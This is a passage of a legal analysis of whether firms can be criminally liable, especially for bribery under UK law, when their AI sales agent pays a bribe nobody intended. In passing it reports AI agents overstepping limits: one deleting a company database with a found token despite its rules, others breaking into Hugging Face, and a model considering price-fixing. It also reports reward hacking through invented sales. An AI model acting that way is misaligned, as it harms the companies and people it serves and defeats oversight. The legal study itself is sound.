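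In the running case, the method produces much less. The agent's goal was to win contracts, which is lawful and no evidence that anyone wanted a bribe. The prediction in the logs shows that the firm *could* have known the payment's likely effect, and the lack of any block on payments to customers' staff suggests carelessness. This might be enough for a civil claim, but carelessness is not enough for bribery. Where an agent has departed from what its users wanted, the method will mostly show negligence, although the paper presents it as a way to apportion everything from intent to negligence.

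### The agent as a tool

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea that software can be an independent actor. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would say "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He described human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

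These remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and the FTC enforces civil rules on consumer protection and competition. Ferguson also does not think that AI companies should answer for everything their products do. In 2024, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that a provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

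In the running case, calling the agent a tool would make the payment the firm's own, but it would not give the firm an intention to bribe. At PocketOS, the agent broke its explicit safety rules and deleted the company's database, using a login token it had found in an unrelated file. The company was responsible for leaving the token where the agent could use it, but nobody would say that the company intended to delete its own database.

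### Legal personality

The opposite approach is to make the agent a legal person, so that it can be guilty itself. The firm would not automatically be guilty too, but the AI could be the guilty employee or agent that *respondeat superior* requires. The law would still have to define what it means for software to intend a crime, which is the problem Ashton's definitions are meant to solve.

The Law Commission gives two reasons to discuss granting AI systems legal personality. Many of the legal problems with AI arise partly because AI systems are not legal persons, and the technology is developing quickly enough that a system advanced enough to justify the change might arrive soon. In July 2025, the Commission cautioned that current systems might not be advanced enough.

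*Operational Agency* collects further arguments for and against legal personality for AI. Supporters say that personality could fill gaps in accountability, especially if the law required each AI "person" to carry insurance for its victims. They also note that personality is divisible, so an AI system could have a few duties without human rights. In 2017, the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the proposal. In the US, Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood.

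The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that developers and deployers could use it as a shield, keeping the profits and leaving the liability with a defendant that owns nothing and cannot go to prison. Insurance would help the victims of an accident, but a fine that an insurer pays is not much of a punishment. Under Roman law, a slave could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and the master was liable up to the value of the fund, or in full for deals that the master had ordered. This settles who is liable for debts without creating a new legal person, but it offers no way to decide whether the master was guilty of a crime.

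### Whether the conviction would still express blame

Suppose Parliament solved these problems and legislated that an AI agent's intent, on a definition like Ashton's, counts as the intent of the firm that deploys it. The firm in the running case could then be guilty of bribery even if its directors had banned bribes, tested the agent carefully and had no reason to expect trouble. A bribery conviction normally conveys that the defendant set out to corrupt someone, but here it would depend on how software had planned a sale. A natural objection is that this would in effect be strict liability.

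The objection is partly wrong. Under strict liability, the prosecutor would have to prove little more than the payment. If the agent had paid the customer's employee by mistake, because of a duplicated account number, a strict rule might convict the firm. A rule that imputes the agent's intent would not, because the agent was not trying to influence anyone. The distinction is worth having, since a system that pays bribes because they work is likely to do it again and to find a way round a simple block, while a duplicated number is a one-off error.

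But the objection is right about the firm. Its directors may be equally innocent in both cases, which differ only in what happens inside the software. So the conviction can express blame only if the software's own conduct deserves it. Abbott and Sarch think this is possible in principle. On their account, which Ashton summarises, someone is culpable if their behaviour shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. An AI system that pursues goals, plans how to achieve them and is aware of the legal rules might show such disregard when it breaks those rules. The vending-machine model that called price-fixing illegal and later considered it anyway comes fairly close to this description. It is still unclear whether such a system can be blamed, rather than just repaired.

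The usual reply is that people once said the same about companies, which have "no soul to damn" and "no body to kick", yet courts convicted them anyway. Ashton takes corporate crime as a sign that intent can exist outside a human mind, but also gives the counterargument that companies can intend things only because they consist of humans who do. The counterargument seems stronger. In *New York Central* and the English cases of 1944, a person had decided to break the law, and the courts attributed that person's guilt to the company. When an agent pays a bribe that nobody wanted, there is no guilt to attribute, so the law would have to create the guilt itself.

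The comparison with companies does answer a narrower complaint, that the new rule would be unfair to careful firms. *Respondeat superior* is already unfair to them in the same way. Hilton was no more to blame for a purchasing agent who ignored instructions than it would have been for software that did so. Anyone who accepts that conviction has little reason to object on the firm's behalf when the agent is a program. The proposal would therefore be a fairly small step for an American federal court, at least on the question of fairness to the company. English law has never accepted that a junior employee's intent makes a company guilty of bribery, so it would be strange for it to accept that a program's does.

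If a firm is liable for bribes paid by its salespeople but not for those paid by its AI agents, it can reduce its legal risk by replacing the salespeople with agents. This incentive is a good reason to make the firm liable for some offence, but the offence need not be bribery. A fine of the same size for failing to control the agent would remove the advantage just as well.

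## Finding intent in the organisation's systems and culture

A court could examine the firm as a whole instead of looking for a guilty human or program. It could consider what the firm's staff collectively knew, which habits the firm tolerated and how it organised its work. Writers who favour this approach often call a company a "real entity", meaning that its routines become independent of the individuals in it and affect how they behave.

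The strongest reason to look for intent in a company's systems and culture is that a company can do something seriously wrong while every individual in it is innocent. Cronin, in *Corporate Criminal Liability Discussion Paper Response*, gives the example of payment protection insurance, which British banks sold on a huge scale to customers who often did not need it or could not claim on it. Suppose a court had considered this dishonest enough to be fraud. The staff were following company policy and industry-wide practice, so nobody would have doubted their honesty, and perhaps no director was dishonest either. As Cronin points out, even the American rule of *respondeat superior* would not then make the bank liable, because it requires one guilty employee.

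### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from a bank in Boston 31 times. Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals above that amount. Each time, the customer handed one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no report. To convict the bank, the prosecutor had to prove that it knew about the withdrawals, knew that the reporting rule covered them, and wilfully failed to report them.

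The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved this instruction. Companies divide their work into small pieces, and the court did not want them to escape liability just because they had divided their information in the same way.

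This doctrine of collective knowledge combines employees' knowledge but not their intentions. The jury still had to find wilfulness, either in a particular employee or in the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different people. English courts have been even less receptive. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, Lord Justice Bingham rejected the idea that several people's separate failings could add up to manslaughter by the company.

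In the running case, suppose that a lawyer at the firm knows the customer forbids its buyers to take money from suppliers, an accounts clerk knows the name of the "consultant", and a salesperson knows that this person is one of the customer's buyers. Their combined knowledge is most of what the second form of bribery requires, which is knowing that it would be improper for the payee to accept the money. But none of the three has any reason to suspect a bribe. The result in *Bank of New England* is easier to accept because the bank had a legal duty to collect information and pass it on, so failing to put the pieces together was close to the offence itself, which is not true of bribery. The doctrine also counts only what employees know, so the prediction in the agent's logs does not count until an employee reads it.

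### Corporate culture in Australia

Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code, which covers federal offences, deals with the act and the fault element separately. An act is the company's if an employee, agent or officer does it within the scope of their job or authority. Intention, knowledge or recklessness is the company's if the company "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager, but also by proving either of two things about the company's culture:

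- It "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law in question.

"Corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice. It can exist throughout the company or only in the part where the offence happened, so the habits of one sales office might be enough.

Part 2.5 has applied to federal offences generally since 2001, but courts have rarely had to consider its culture provisions. One reason is that the Australian Parliament excluded Part 2.5 from some of the areas where it would have been most useful, such as the financial services offences in the Corporations Act. Another is probably that a culture is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

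AI agents create a more basic difficulty, because software is not an employee, an officer or an agent in the legal sense. The payment in the running case may therefore not be the firm's act at all, however bad the firm's culture is. It is also less obvious how culture would affect software. A new salesperson learns from colleagues what the firm really expects, while an AI agent already has tendencies from its training at another company. If the agent had read ten years of the firm's emails in which salespeople arranged "consultancy fees" for buyers, and had copied the practice, it would be fair to say that the firm's culture led to the bribe. Culture would explain very little if the firm's records contained nothing of the kind.

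The provision about failing to maintain a culture of compliance would be easier to use, because the firm may have given no thought to what its agent should refuse to do. But using it would mean convicting the firm of an intentional crime for neglect.

### Systems intentionality

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has a more precise version of the idea, called systems intentionality. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, an email to other lawyers, Bant (2024) describes it as a "holistic model of corporate responsibility". A system of conduct is a way of organising work to achieve something, so the systems a company adopts and keeps can show its purpose, without the need to find a person who held it.

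Suppose a lender's software adds an insurance policy that nobody asked for to every tenth loan. This may be a bug if it happens once, but if it goes on for three years while the lender collects the premiums and answers complaints with a standard letter, it looks like how the lender makes money. A court could reach that conclusion without knowing who wrote the code. It wouldn't matter whether clerks or computers added the policies, so the theory is a natural candidate for cases involving AI.

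Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran a college whose students could pay their fees with government loans. The college knew that recruiters might enrol people who were unsuitable for the courses or did not realise they had enrolled. As safeguards, staff telephoned new students to check the enrolment and, before their fees became payable, the college withdrew students who had not engaged with the course. In 2015 it removed both safeguards. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, the college claimed and kept about A$54 million for unwitting or unsuitable students.

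The court held that this was unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. The law firm Ashurst notes in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* that the court did so without evidence that the people who made the decision wanted students to be harmed. A senior executive, who was acting chief executive for part of the period, was also liable for being knowingly involved.

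Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, discussed corporate intention at length and cited Bant's work. Bant thinks their reasoning is general enough to apply across civil and criminal law. That may be right in Australia, but the case gives limited support for using the theory to convict anyone of a crime like bribery. It was a civil case, the other five judges did not adopt the theory, and conduct can be unconscionable even if nobody intended the harm.

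### When the agent follows the system, and when it departs from it

Under systems intentionality, whether the firm in the running case had the required intent depends on how it set up its agent and what it did afterwards.

Suppose the agent had a filter that blocked payments to customers' staff. The filter stopped some payments each month, and the firm's success rate was disappointing. The engineers removed the filter because it slowed the agent down, the sales team raised the agent's targets, and the finance team doubled the agent's budget for consultants. The bribes began within weeks. This is close to *Productivity Partners*. The firm removed a safeguard against a known risk, and the system then did what anyone who looked at all three changes together would have expected. The theory is most useful here because no individual made all three changes. If one manager had made them to let the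 bribes through, that manager would be guilty and a prosecutor would hardly need the theory.

This approach also works fairly well if the firm *kept* a system that bribed. Suppose the agent paid buyers at four customers over six months, the payments appeared in the firm's quarterly reviews, and the firm renewed the agent's budget each time. Although the first payment may have surprised everyone, by the fourth it is hard to deny that bribery was part of how the firm won contracts.

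In the basic version, though, the agent pays one buyer, and nobody has removed a safeguard or seen an earlier payment. If its instructions also prohibit bribes, the firm designed a system for winning contracts lawfully, and the agent departed from it. Inferring the firm's purpose from that system then counts in the firm's favour.

A prosecutor could reply that the agent *is* the system, so the agent's tendencies show the system's purpose. If the agent nearly always paid the buyer when the bid was rerun, the bribe was not a chance event. But that would show a tendency rather than a purpose, just as a car model whose brakes tend to fail is not designed to crash. The tendency becomes evidence of what the firm wanted only if the firm keeps using the agent after discovering the tendency, or after having a good chance to discover it. Systems intentionality is therefore of little use in proving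 intent when a misaligned agent first does something unexpected.

### The extended corporate mind

The American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has a theory made for software. Its starting point is a thought experiment that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook, including the address of a museum. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies this to companies. The argument goes roughly like this:

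1. A mind includes any system that gives enough help with thinking, for example by storing information or improving decisions.
2. The law already treats companies as having states of mind, which it finds in the thinking their employees do for them.
3. Software now does some of that thinking. It decides who gets a loan, what price to charge and when to sell shares.
4. What matters is the role that a process plays in the company's thinking, and not whether it happens in a brain or on a server.
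5. So the law should sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" what is stored on its servers and "intends" what its automated systems decide.

In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis proposes that courts treat a company that uses algorithms to fill employees' roles as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behave in the same way. Courts would infer that state of mind from the pattern of conduct, so they would not need a theory of what the software itself intended. Diamantis calls ideas like robot minds "science fictions" that would put lawmakers off.

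This left open whether something software does is the company's *act*. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) argues that it is if the company controls the software and benefits from it, the same grounds on which employees' acts are legally treated as the company's. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) goes further and would treat an algorithm just like a human employee if the company's control over it and benefit from it are "substantial".

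The running case passes that test because the firm can restrict the agent or switch it off, and the firm keeps the contract. If a salesperson had paid a buyer, called the payment a consultancy fee and won the contract, a jury would probably infer a bribe, so under the rule of equal treatment the jury could infer the same about the firm.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself and trusts them, whereas nobody at the firm wrote, read or agreed with the agent's prediction that the payment would work. Diamantis could reply that the firm trusts its agent more than Otto trusts his notebook, since it lets the agent act on its conclusions unchecked. That reply is fair for decisions the firm delegated, but weaker for a bribe that the agent's instructions prohibited, which is more like an entry that somebody else slipped into the notebook. The inference from conduct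 is also less reliable for software, because jurors know why salespeople pay buyers but not why an agent does.

In England, the rule would also have the odd effect of making the firm's guilt depend on whose job the agent does. Equal treatment means treating the agent like the employee it replaces, so the firm would be innocent in the basic case, just as it would be if a junior salesperson had paid the bribe. But an agent that runs a whole division has replaced a senior manager, whose crimes are attributed to the firm, so the firm would be guilty. This seems better than the present law, under which handing a division to software protects the firm. To achieve it, Parliament would have to extend the senior manager test beyond human beings and accept the inference about intention.

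### A formula for what a company knows

If a company knows whatever is on its servers, it knows an absurd amount, including the contents of millions of emails that nobody will ever open. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to solve this by measuring how easily and reliably a company could establish a given fact. The score runs from 0 to 1:

**knowledge score = speed factor × reliability**

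The speed factor is a reference time divided by the sum of the reference time and the search time. An instant search scores 1, and one that takes the reference time scores one half. Reliability is the chance that every step goes right, calculated as the product of the chances for each step, assuming their errors are independent. If the company has several ways to find the fact, the highest score counts. The company "knows" the fact if that score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal context.

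Suppose the firm in the running case can search its records for payments to customers' staff in 2 seconds, and the reference time is 10 seconds. The speed factor is 10 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 0.83. The search finds the relevant records 95% of the time, and a language model that checks them is right 90% of the time, so reliability is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Multiplying speed by reliability gives a score of about 0.71. This is above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in a simulation, so the firm knows about the payment. If the search took 4 seconds, the score would be about 0.61 and the firm would not know.

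No court should accept that a firm's guilt depends on two seconds, especially for a payment that sat in its accounts for months. Perrier's simulation has the same problem. It compared two imaginary companies with 62 documents each, some of them incriminating. On one question, the company with the older system found everything it needed and made no mistakes, but it took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, so the formula counted it as not knowing the answer. A longer reference time would fix that example, but someone has to choose the reference time and the threshold, and those choices decide the case. Perrier presents the simulation as a toy and leaves setting thresholds to future research.

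The formula is more useful for showing how easily a company *could* have found something out. In the same simulation, some documents used phrases like "market harmony" in place of "price fixing". A simple keyword search can miss euphemisms like this one or "consultancy fee", but a search by meaning can find them. Perrier distinguishes actual knowledge, which requires the company to have run the search, from constructive knowledge, which is what it ought to have known. In the basic version of the running case, nobody ran a search before the payment, so the firm had at most constructive knowledge, which is not enough for bribery. But a firm that could have checked every payee in two seconds and never did would find it hard to argue that it was careful.

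### Horder's objection

Horder thinks this approach rests on a category mistake. Fraud and bribery happen at a particular time and place, when someone makes a false statement or hands over money. A culture, system or set of procedures is an ongoing "state of affairs", which Horder calls "acausal". It may explain why somebody committed fraud, but it cannot be the fraud itself.

Horder also asks what should happen if the bad culture belonged to a small group in an otherwise honest firm. The law professor Celia Wells would let the firm escape liability if the offence was against its "established internal policy". Horder asks in reply at what level the policy must be established. If the board must establish it, the theory again depends on who has supreme authority in the company, a question it was supposed to avoid.

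A culture is not an act, but most of the theories do not need it to be one, because they use it as the fault element. A human's intention is also an ongoing state. Someone can intend for months to rob a bank, and that intention is relevant to guilt even though it is not the robbery. Similarly, under the Australian Code, a person's conduct supplies the act and the company's culture supplies the fault. In the running case, the act would be the payment, which happened on a particular day, and Diamantis's test of control and benefit offers a way to treat it as the firm's. A system can also involve a specific decision with a date and consequences, such as the college's decision to remove its safeguards in *Productivity Partners*.

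Cronin adds that companies act intentionally through their policies, which they can change. On this view, a court could presume that a company intends the natural results of its policies and let the company rebut the presumption. This would deal with the insurance example, where the sales policy was the problem. It would not help much with a misaligned agent, since the firm's policy was against bribery.

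Horder's objection still holds in part, because a general attitude is not an intention to commit a particular crime. A culture of cutting corners is not directed at a specific payment to a specific buyer in the way that an intention to rob a bank is directed at robbing a bank. It usually proves that the firm did not care enough whether such things happened, which is serious but amounts to recklessness or negligence, not an intention to bribe. In the version with the removed filter, the connection to the crime is much closer and a conviction for bribery might be fair, but such cases will be a minority.

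Horder concludes that evidence about a company's systems is better used to excuse the company than to convict it. Good procedures show that management has made crime unacceptable to most employees, or at least harder to commit unnoticed. If the law excuses companies that achieve this, others have a reason to copy them instead of covering up crimes or putting all the blame on one employee. Such evidence is also easier for the company to produce, because it already has the records and knows why it made its choices, whereas a prosecutor who has to prove a culture must reconstruct it from outside.

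This leads towards an offence of failing to prevent crime, with a defence for companies that had proper procedures. The court would still examine the firm's systems, but the firm would have to justify them, and a conviction would establish only that it failed to stop a bribe. Finland has gone some way towards this, since its criminal code, as Horder notes, lets a court fine a company if those running it did not take the care needed to prevent an offence. Australia, which had put corporate culture into its Criminal Code in 1995, added an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery in 2024, with a defence of adequate procedures. Under a rule like that, the firm in the running case would have to explain why it was reasonable to run the agent without a filter, and the prosecutor would not need to prove why the engineers removed it.

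## How failure-to-prevent offences work, and whether they cover an AI agent

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence if someone associated with it commits a particular crime, such as bribery, and the company cannot show that it had proper procedures to prevent it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the directors knew or wanted, but must prove that an associated person committed the underlying crime. If an AI agent acting alone pays a bribe that no human planned, nobody has committed that crime. The existing offences therefore cover an agent's conduct only when a person associated with the company is guilty of the underlying crime.

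### The original offence and its successors

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 applies to companies and partnerships of any size, including foreign ones that do part of their business in the UK. The section refers to the business as "C" and to the person associated with it as "A". To convict C, a prosecutor has to prove three things:

1. A is "a person who performs services for or on behalf of C".
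2. A bribed someone. This means that A committed either the general offence of bribery (section 1) or the offence of bribing a foreign public official (section 6).
3. A intended to win or keep business, or some business advantage, for C.

The prosecutor must prove A's crime beyond reasonable doubt, but A need not have been tried for it. C's own state of mind is irrelevant. C has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent bribery by people associated with it. It has to show only that this is more likely than not, but without records it will probably be convicted.

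Parliament has since used the same model for other crimes. The Criminal Finances Act 2017 created two offences of failing to prevent people from helping others to evade tax, one for UK tax and one for foreign tax. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has been in force since 1 September 2025 (Clifford Chance, *Failure to prevent fraud*, 2026).

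| | Bribery (section 7, 2010 Act) | Helping tax evasion (sections 45 and 46, 2017 Act) | Fraud (section 199, 2023 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate offence | Bribery under section 1 or 6 | Facilitating the evasion of UK or foreign tax | A listed fraud offence, or helping someone to commit one |
| Associated person | Anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company | An employee, agent or other provider of services, acting in that capacity | An employee, agent, subsidiary or other provider of services, or a subsidiary's employee |
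| Intended benefit | Business, or a business advantage, for the company | None required | Any benefit to the company, or to a client the associate serves on its behalf |
| Size of company | Any | Any | Large only |
| Defence, which the company must prove | "Adequate procedures" | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none |
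| Penalty | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine |

"Reasonable" may be a slightly easier standard to meet than "adequate". Horder points out that inadequate procedures can occasionally be reasonable for a while, for example when a company has just taken over another and hasn't yet upgraded the acquired company's controls.

The size limit on the fraud offence matters more. The offence covers only large organisations, meaning those that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Of the UK's 5.5 million businesses in 2022, only about 8,000 had 250 or more employees. Horder objects that if failing to prevent fraud is wrong enough to be a crime, it is wrong for small firms too, and that small firms trying to grow quickly are among the most likely to have staff who commit fraud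 for them.

AI agents make this limit stranger, because only people with contracts of employment count as employees. A company with a turnover of £50 million, assets of £10 million and 300 staff is large because it meets the turnover and staff conditions. If it replaces 100 of its staff with AI agents, it soon meets only the turnover condition, and the fraud offence no longer applies to it, even for frauds by its remaining staff.

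### Why this is not vicarious liability

When a firm's salesperson pays a bribe, section 7 makes the firm guilty of failing to prevent bribery, whereas vicarious liability would make it guilty of bribery itself. Horder regards failure to prevent bribery as an offence in its own right, even though the salesperson's crime triggers it. On this view the failure belongs to the board as a whole, because the board is responsible for preventing crime by the people who do the company's work.

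Failure-to-prevent offences differ from vicarious liability because they give the company a defence based on its own conduct. Much as with vicarious liability, the prosecutor proves somebody else's crime and nothing about the company. O'Sullivan, in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* (2025), calls this first stage "modified strict liability". When Hilton's purchasing agent threatened a supplier against orders, the company was still liable under the American rule. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, those orders would have been evidence for the defence, though the company would probably have needed more than an instruction.

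Under section 14 of the Bribery Act, if a company is itself guilty of bribery, any director or other senior officer who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. Section 14 does not apply to the offence of failing to prevent bribery.

Although the offence is the company's own, a court considers the company's procedures only after the prosecutor has proved the associated person's crime. A company with no anti-bribery procedures is not guilty under section 7 until an associated person pays a bribe. The law firm Dentons likewise says that inadequate systems are not by themselves a crime under the fraud offence.

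### When a person approves, prompts or ignores the payment

If a human associated with the firm is guilty, section 7 works well, and it makes little difference that the human used an AI agent.

Suppose the agent in the running case put the "consultancy fee" forward for approval, and a regional sales manager approved it, knowing what it was for. A court presumes that an employee performs services for the employer unless someone proves otherwise, and the manager plainly wanted the firm to win the contract. The firm is therefore guilty under section 7 unless its procedures were adequate. Unlike the senior manager test, section 7 does not depend on the manager's rank, so the result would be the same if a junior accounts clerk had approved the fee knowing its purpose.

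The result is also clear if a junior salesperson told the agent to pay the buyer. It is bribery whether a person makes the payment "directly or through a third party", so using software would not protect the salesperson. Section 7 adds most to the other rules in this case, because a junior salesperson's guilt does not count as the firm's at common law or under section 250. Without section 7, the firm would not be liable.

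The fraud offence can likewise make a company criminally liable when a junior employee commits fraud. In a variation on WilmerHale's example, an assistant in investor relations, rather than the finance director, dishonestly approves an announcement that they know might be false, in order to raise the share price. The company is not guilty of fraud, because the assistant is too junior, but if it is a large organisation, it may be guilty of failing to prevent fraud.

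The case of the manager who noticed that the payee worked for the customer, and decided not to ask, is harder. Wilful blindness can count as knowledge, but the manager must also have offered, promised or given something. If renewing the agent's budget between instalments counts as giving the next instalment, section 7 applies. If the manager only read about the payment after it was complete, the firm has committed no offence under section 7. The firm could still be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if the manager later committed false accounting, one of the listed fraud offences, by passing the misleading label to the auditors. For that, the firm must be a large organisation and the manager must have meant to benefit it.

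AI agents can also hire people. Suppose the agent has used a freelance sales representative for months to find customers, and now has the freelancer pass money to the buyer. If the freelancer knows what the money is for, the freelancer is guilty of bribery and is very likely an associated person, because the capacity in which someone performs services "does not matter". The firm could then be guilty because of someone no human there has heard of. But a court has to disregard the bribe itself when deciding whether someone is associated with the firm. A courier whom the agent hired only to hand over the money performed no other service, so probably would not count.

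### Whether software can be an associated person

In the basic version of the running case, no human at the firm knew about the payment, so the prosecutor would have to argue that the AI agent itself is A.

In everyday English, the agent performs services for the firm when it finds customers, negotiates with them and makes payments. Section 8 of the Bribery Act, which defines an associated person, requires courts to consider "all the relevant circumstances" and not only the formal relationship. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, the test is the "actual activities being undertaken by A at the time", not A's general position.

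All of this helps a court decide *which* persons are associated with a firm, but it doesn't help with something that isn't a person. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in a statute "includes a body of persons corporate or unincorporate", a definition that dates from 1889. The Financial Conduct Authority's glossary defines *person* similarly, as a natural person, a legal person and, for example, a partnership. The word "includes" leaves the statutory definition open in theory, but the definition adds groups of persons to human beings, and an AI agent is not such a group.

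The rest of the Bribery Act fits this reading. An individual who commits bribery can be imprisoned or fined, and "any other person" can be fined. Neither penalty makes sense for software that has no body and no money. For bribes paid abroad, the Act lists who has a "close connection" with the UK. The list includes British citizens, UK residents, UK companies and Scottish partnerships, but nothing like a machine.

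Section 8 gives a company's "employee, agent or subsidiary" as examples of associated persons, and the Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA* summarises the newer offence in similar terms. "Agent" has its legal meaning in both, so it does not cover AI agents.

The Law Commission seems to take the same view. In its 2025 paper on AI, it described these offences as applying when "an associated natural person commits the offence". That description excludes software, though it is slightly too narrow because a subsidiary company can also be an associated person.

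### Guilt, and the words "would be"

Even if the agent were a person, it would also have to have committed bribery. Under section 7(3), A bribes someone only if A "is, or would be, guilty of an offence under section 1 or 6". The words "would be" seem at first to help the prosecutor, because the agent paid a customer's employee to secure a contract, and a human who did the same for the same reason would be guilty.

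But the natural reading of "would be" is narrower, and means that A would be guilty if a court tried the case. The sentence goes on to say that it does not matter whether anyone has prosecuted A. On this reading, the prosecutor can proceed against the company even if A has died or left the country.

The next line of section 7(3) contains another "would be", which is a better clue to how Parliament uses the phrase. Suppose an Italian consultant who lives in Italy pays a bribe there for a British firm. The consultant commits no offence under section 1, because someone who pays a bribe wholly abroad is guilty only if they have a close connection with the UK. Under section 7(3), the court must ignore that requirement, so the firm can still be guilty. Similarly, under the Criminal Finances Act, the court must consider whether an associated person's conduct in a foreign tax evasion case would be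 a crime "if the foreign tax evasion offence were a UK tax evasion offence". In both statutes, Parliament specified what the court should imagine, which would have been unnecessary if "would be" allowed the court to imagine anything. Neither statute requires the court to imagine that A is human or had an intention that A lacked.

The fraud offence doesn't contain the phrase "would be". An associated person must have committed a fraud offence, which means "an act which constitutes" one of the listed offences. Software can send a false statement, but the statement doesn't constitute fraud unless someone was dishonest. According to Dentons, the list covers fraud, certain offences under the Theft Act, fraudulent trading and tax fraud. It doesn't include the offence of recklessly misleading investors, which would be easier to prove against the people who deployed an AI system that made false statements.

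The prosecutor can't rely on the guilt of the customer's employee who took the money either. Taking a bribe is an offence under section 2, but section 7 covers only offences under sections 1 and 6. The employee is also unlikely to be associated with the firm, because once the court disregards the bribe, the "consultant" did nothing for the firm.

So the firm is not guilty of failing to prevent bribery, and it never has to defend its procedures. This result is odd in the version where the firm removed the agent's filter on payments to customers' staff. Removing the filter was a serious failure to prevent bribery, but there is no predicate offence if nobody at the firm meant or knew that the agent would pay bribes.

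In practice, a firm might admit the offence anyway. WilmerHale observe that a company accepts that the underlying crime took place when it negotiates an outcome with prosecutors, whereas a jury in a contested trial tests every element of that crime. A firm whose AI agent acted alone would have an unusually good reason to go to trial.

### Whether software can intend to benefit the firm

The requirement of an intended benefit is easier to apply to software than the other requirements. The firm told its agent to win contracts. If the agent made the payment as a step towards winning one, then on Ashton's definitions it intended to obtain business for the firm, as section 7 requires of A. A prosecutor would still need a court to accept such definitions, but the evidence would be fairly simple: the instruction, the payment and any log entries that connect them.

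But a misaligned agent does not always act for the firm. Horder gives the example of a financial adviser at a bank who persuades a customer to invest in a business without disclosing that the adviser owns it. The bank may have to compensate the customer, but it is not guilty of failing to prevent fraud, because the adviser acted for personal gain. The closest equivalent for software is probably reward hacking. For example, an agent might invent sales to customers because its engineers judge it by the number of sales it records. The firm may gain nothing and could lose money.

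Horder suggests that courts should interpret "benefit" to include furthering the firm's overarching commercial goals. That would help where an agent lies to investors to raise money for the firm, but not where it has found a way to score well without doing its job. So even if Parliament declared AI agents to be associated persons, the benefit requirement would exclude some of the misaligned behaviour that people worry about, though the tax offences have no such requirement. It is hard to say that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting for OpenAI's benefit, and hacking isn't a predicate for any of these offences anyway.

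### The best argument that section 7 already applies

No court appears to have decided whether section 7 covers an AI agent. A prosecutor who wanted to use it against the firm in the basic case could argue as follows:

1. Parliament created section 7 to make businesses control whoever does their work. It therefore defined an associated person by what A does and not by A's status.
2. The statutory definition of "person" is open-ended, and can stretch to something that does a person's job.
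3. The agent does a salesperson's job, so it is A.
4. The agent paid the buyer as a means of winning the contract, so it "would be guilty" if it were human.
5. This is not unfair to the firm, because a conviction means only that it failed to prevent the payment, and it can still escape by proving that its procedures were adequate.

Premise 5 is a good one, because section 7 has two advantages over a rule that attributed the agent's intention to the firm. It gives a careful firm a defence, and the offence it creates describes a careless firm's fault quite accurately. Premise 1 is also a fair account of the section's purpose, at least where the workers are people.

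The argument fails at premises 2 and 4. "Person" must have the same meaning in sections 1 and 7, because A bribes someone under section 7 only if A is guilty under section 1 or 6. If an AI agent is a person for one purpose, it is a person for the other, and a prosecutor could charge the agent itself with bribery. Nobody thinks Parliament intended this in 2010. Premise 4 also requires the court to imagine that the software is a person and that its prediction amounts to a guilty intention, though neither is in the section. As with the senior manager test, a court would be reluctant to stretch a criminal statute this far, so the argument would very probably lose. It is much better as a reason for Parliament to change the law than as a reading of the current law.

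The Law Commission mentions that Dsouza, writing in 2021, thought the existing criminal law could cope with AI, at least in the medium term. This is plausible for agents that people supervise closely, since someone will often have approved the payment or asked for it. It becomes less plausible as firms remove those people. A sales department of 50 has 50 employees whose crimes could make the firm guilty under section 7. If the firm replaces them with one AI agent and an engineer who looks after it, the number falls to one, and the engineer may never see a payment.

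### The developer and other suppliers

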